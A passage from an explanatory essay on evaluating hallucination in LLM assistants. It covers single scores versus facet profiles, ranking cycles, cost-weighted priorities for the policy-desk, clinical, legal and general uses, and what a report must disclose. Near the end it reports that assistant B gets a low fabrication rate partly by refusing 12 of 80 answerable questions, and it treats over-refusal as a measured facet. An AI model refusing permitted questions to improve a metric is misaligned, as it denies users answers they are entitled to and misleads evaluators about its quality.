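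One argument for a combined score is that a company can usually choose only one assistant, so it has to weigh the facets against each other anyway. To calculate the score, it must write down the weights, while someone looking at a profile may weigh the facets by impression. This is a good reason for a company to calculate a score for its own decision, but a weaker reason to publish one score for everybody, because the same error can do more harm at one company than at another.

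Publishing the underlying counts is a better safeguard against selective reporting than a single score, because anyone can then try another formula. Defenders of a single score can object that a profile lets vendors quote whatever suits them, and each of the three commercial products could advertise a first place. But a vendor can also choose a flattering formula for a single score, and Google would do best with a penalty of zero.

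The argument from incentives is stronger. Developers pay most attention to the numbers at the top of leaderboards, so Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the main scores rather than in separate hallucination tests that few people read. This could change how developers train models, but they would also pay less attention to any facet the main score omits. For instance, a main score that combined only accuracy and fabrication would give developers no reason to improve citations.

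One reason to report a profile of scores is the evidence that the facets are separate abilities. Roig found that models good at finding facts may still fabricate, and on the FACTS tests a model's rank on recall poorly predicted its rank on grounding. An average can therefore hide a serious weakness. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar overall accuracy in English. Half of the pairs were within 1.24 points overall, but the typical gap within categories was between 4.5 and 5 points. Some of the gap within categories is due to chance, because each category has fewer questions than the whole test, so a profile needs margins of error.

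A combined score can also hide how an answer failed. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a test on professional documents, ranks models by the share of tasks they solve completely, so an answer that misses one detail counts the same as one that is invented throughout. A developer would need separate scores for each facet to know what to fix.

Another premise is that no set of weights suits every use. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the large evaluation suite HELM, accepts this but adds that single numbers help simplify decisions. Publishing scores at several penalties, as Rosario and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise when only one trade-off matters. With five or six facets, there are too many combinations of weights to publish.

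Some methods of combining facets also produce rankings that contradict themselves. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked at HELM results for questions on formal logic, where three measures gave these orders:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

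If a model needs to do better on two of three measures to beat another, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, so no model is best. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects when they searched across sets of three measures. Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then change the order of the others. On history questions, adding the weaker Llama-2 reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed.

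A combined score is still possible despite these problems. Gordienko and colleagues show that voting works when the measures' rankings share enough structure. A sum of the original scores with fixed weights also avoids both problems, because each model's total depends only on its own results. But meaningful weights are hard to find. Unless the evaluator can estimate how much harm each kind of error does, there is no natural basis for deciding how many points of citation support equal one point of completeness.

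Evaluators should publish a profile, with counts, and let each company combine the facets for its own use. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends a profile, and recommends that anyone who does combine the scores declare the weights before scoring and justify them by the intended use. A company that finds weights hard to choose can set a limit instead. It might reject any assistant that fabricates on more than 15% of unanswerable questions, then pick the remaining assistant with the highest extraction accuracy. That rule would select B over A without needing weights for the two facets.

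### Which facets matter for which use

Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. The cost of an error also depends on whether someone notices it in time. For each kind of error, the expected cost per 1,000 questions is:

expected cost = r × (1 − c) × d

Here r is the number of such errors per 1,000 questions, c is the chance that someone catches an error before it does harm, and d is the harm an error does if nobody catches it.

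Suppose that the travel assistant cites the wrong sentence 30 times per 1,000 questions. Employees notice 90% of these errors by opening the handbook, and each unnoticed error costs 20 francs in wasted time. The expected cost is 30 × 0.1 × 20 = 60 francs. Suppose that the assistant also leaves out the approval rule 10 times per 1,000 questions. Employees notice only 10% of these omissions, and each of the others leads to a rejected claim that costs 200 francs, so the expected cost is 10 × 0.9 × 200 = 1,800 francs. The omissions happen a third as often as the wrong citations but cost 30 times as much in total. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own from complaints and corrections.

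The same reasoning gives an order of priority for four common uses:

| Use | Most important facets | Less important |
|---|---|---|
| Staff policy desk | Fabrication rate, completeness, contradictions | Factual correctness |
| Clinical records | Completeness, faithfulness | Over-refusal |
| Legal research | Citation support, completeness | Fluent answers without sources |
| General assistant | Factual correctness, over-refusal | Harmless, labelled additions |

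At a staff policy desk, employees ask the assistant because they don't want to read the handbook, so they are unlikely to catch an invented limit or a missing condition. The finance department may catch it, but only after the employee has paid for a hotel. A refusal does less harm, since someone in human resources can answer the question. Factual correctness matters less because most of the rules come from the company's own documents.

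A company can also use these costs to choose the penalty k, which is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one, both compared with declining to answer. If a right answer saves an employee 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes two hours, k is 12, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 92% sure. If a check by the finance department prevents half of the wrong answers from doing harm, the average loss falls to one hour and k to 6, which lowers the threshold to 86%.

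In summaries of clinical records, an omission can be the most dangerous error because it gives the doctor nothing to check. An invented diagnosis at least appears on the page, where a doctor who knows the patient may question it. If nobody does, staff may copy it into the record, and later summaries that are faithful to the record will repeat it. Evaluators should also test questions about missing fields, because "The record lists no allergies" and "The patient has no allergies" could lead to different treatment. A refusal usually does less harm because the doctor can open the record, though in an emergency even that delay may matter.

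Lawyers can check an assistant's citations and have strong professional reasons to do so. They can verify in seconds that a case exists, so it is more valuable to test whether the case supports the claim and is still good law. Checking that requires reading, which a tired lawyer may skip. Completeness matters because the answer won't show that a contrary case is missing, and the other side may find that case first. If the assistant refuses to answer, the lawyer can search another way.

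Users of a general assistant ask about many subjects, often without a document that settles the answer, so they need true answers more than strict faithfulness to whatever the assistant retrieved. They may also stop using an assistant that keeps declining easy questions. But when a user uploads a lease and asks about its terms, the priorities are the same as for the policy desk. The stakes vary too much for a single penalty, so the evaluator should report results at several penalties and report questions about supplied documents separately.

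### What a report must state

A hallucination rate is interpretable only if its publisher states:

- which facet it measures, and whether true additions count as errors;
- what the numerator and denominator are, with the counts;
- how many questions were unanswerable, and whether the answer was missing from the whole collection or only from the retrieved passages;
- how the evaluator classified refusals, hedges, denials of the question's premise, and failed or empty replies;
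- the full prompt, including any instruction to decline and any scoring rule;
- the version and settings of the system, and the type and length of the documents;
- who or what judged the answers, with which prompt, and how often the judge agreed with people on the same facet, since a change of definition in the prompt can reverse many verdicts;
- any penalty or weights, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results;
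- the margin of error, based on the number of different questions and not on repeated runs;
- who carried out and paid for the test.

To interpret an abstention rate, readers also need to know whether the model declined the right questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) found that rankings by common refusal measures mostly reflect how often models are right or how often they refuse, rather than how well their refusals match what they don't know. For document-grounded answers, a table of right, wrong and declined replies to answerable and unanswerable questions, like the one for A and B, gives most of this information.

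A clear statement of B's results would be: "The assistant gave a specific answer to 2 of the 20 questions about rules that the handbook does not contain (10%, 95% confidence interval 3% to 30%). It also declined 12 of the 80 questions that the handbook answers." Readers can then see that the fabrication rate is uncertain and that B achieved it partly by refusing questions it should have answered.
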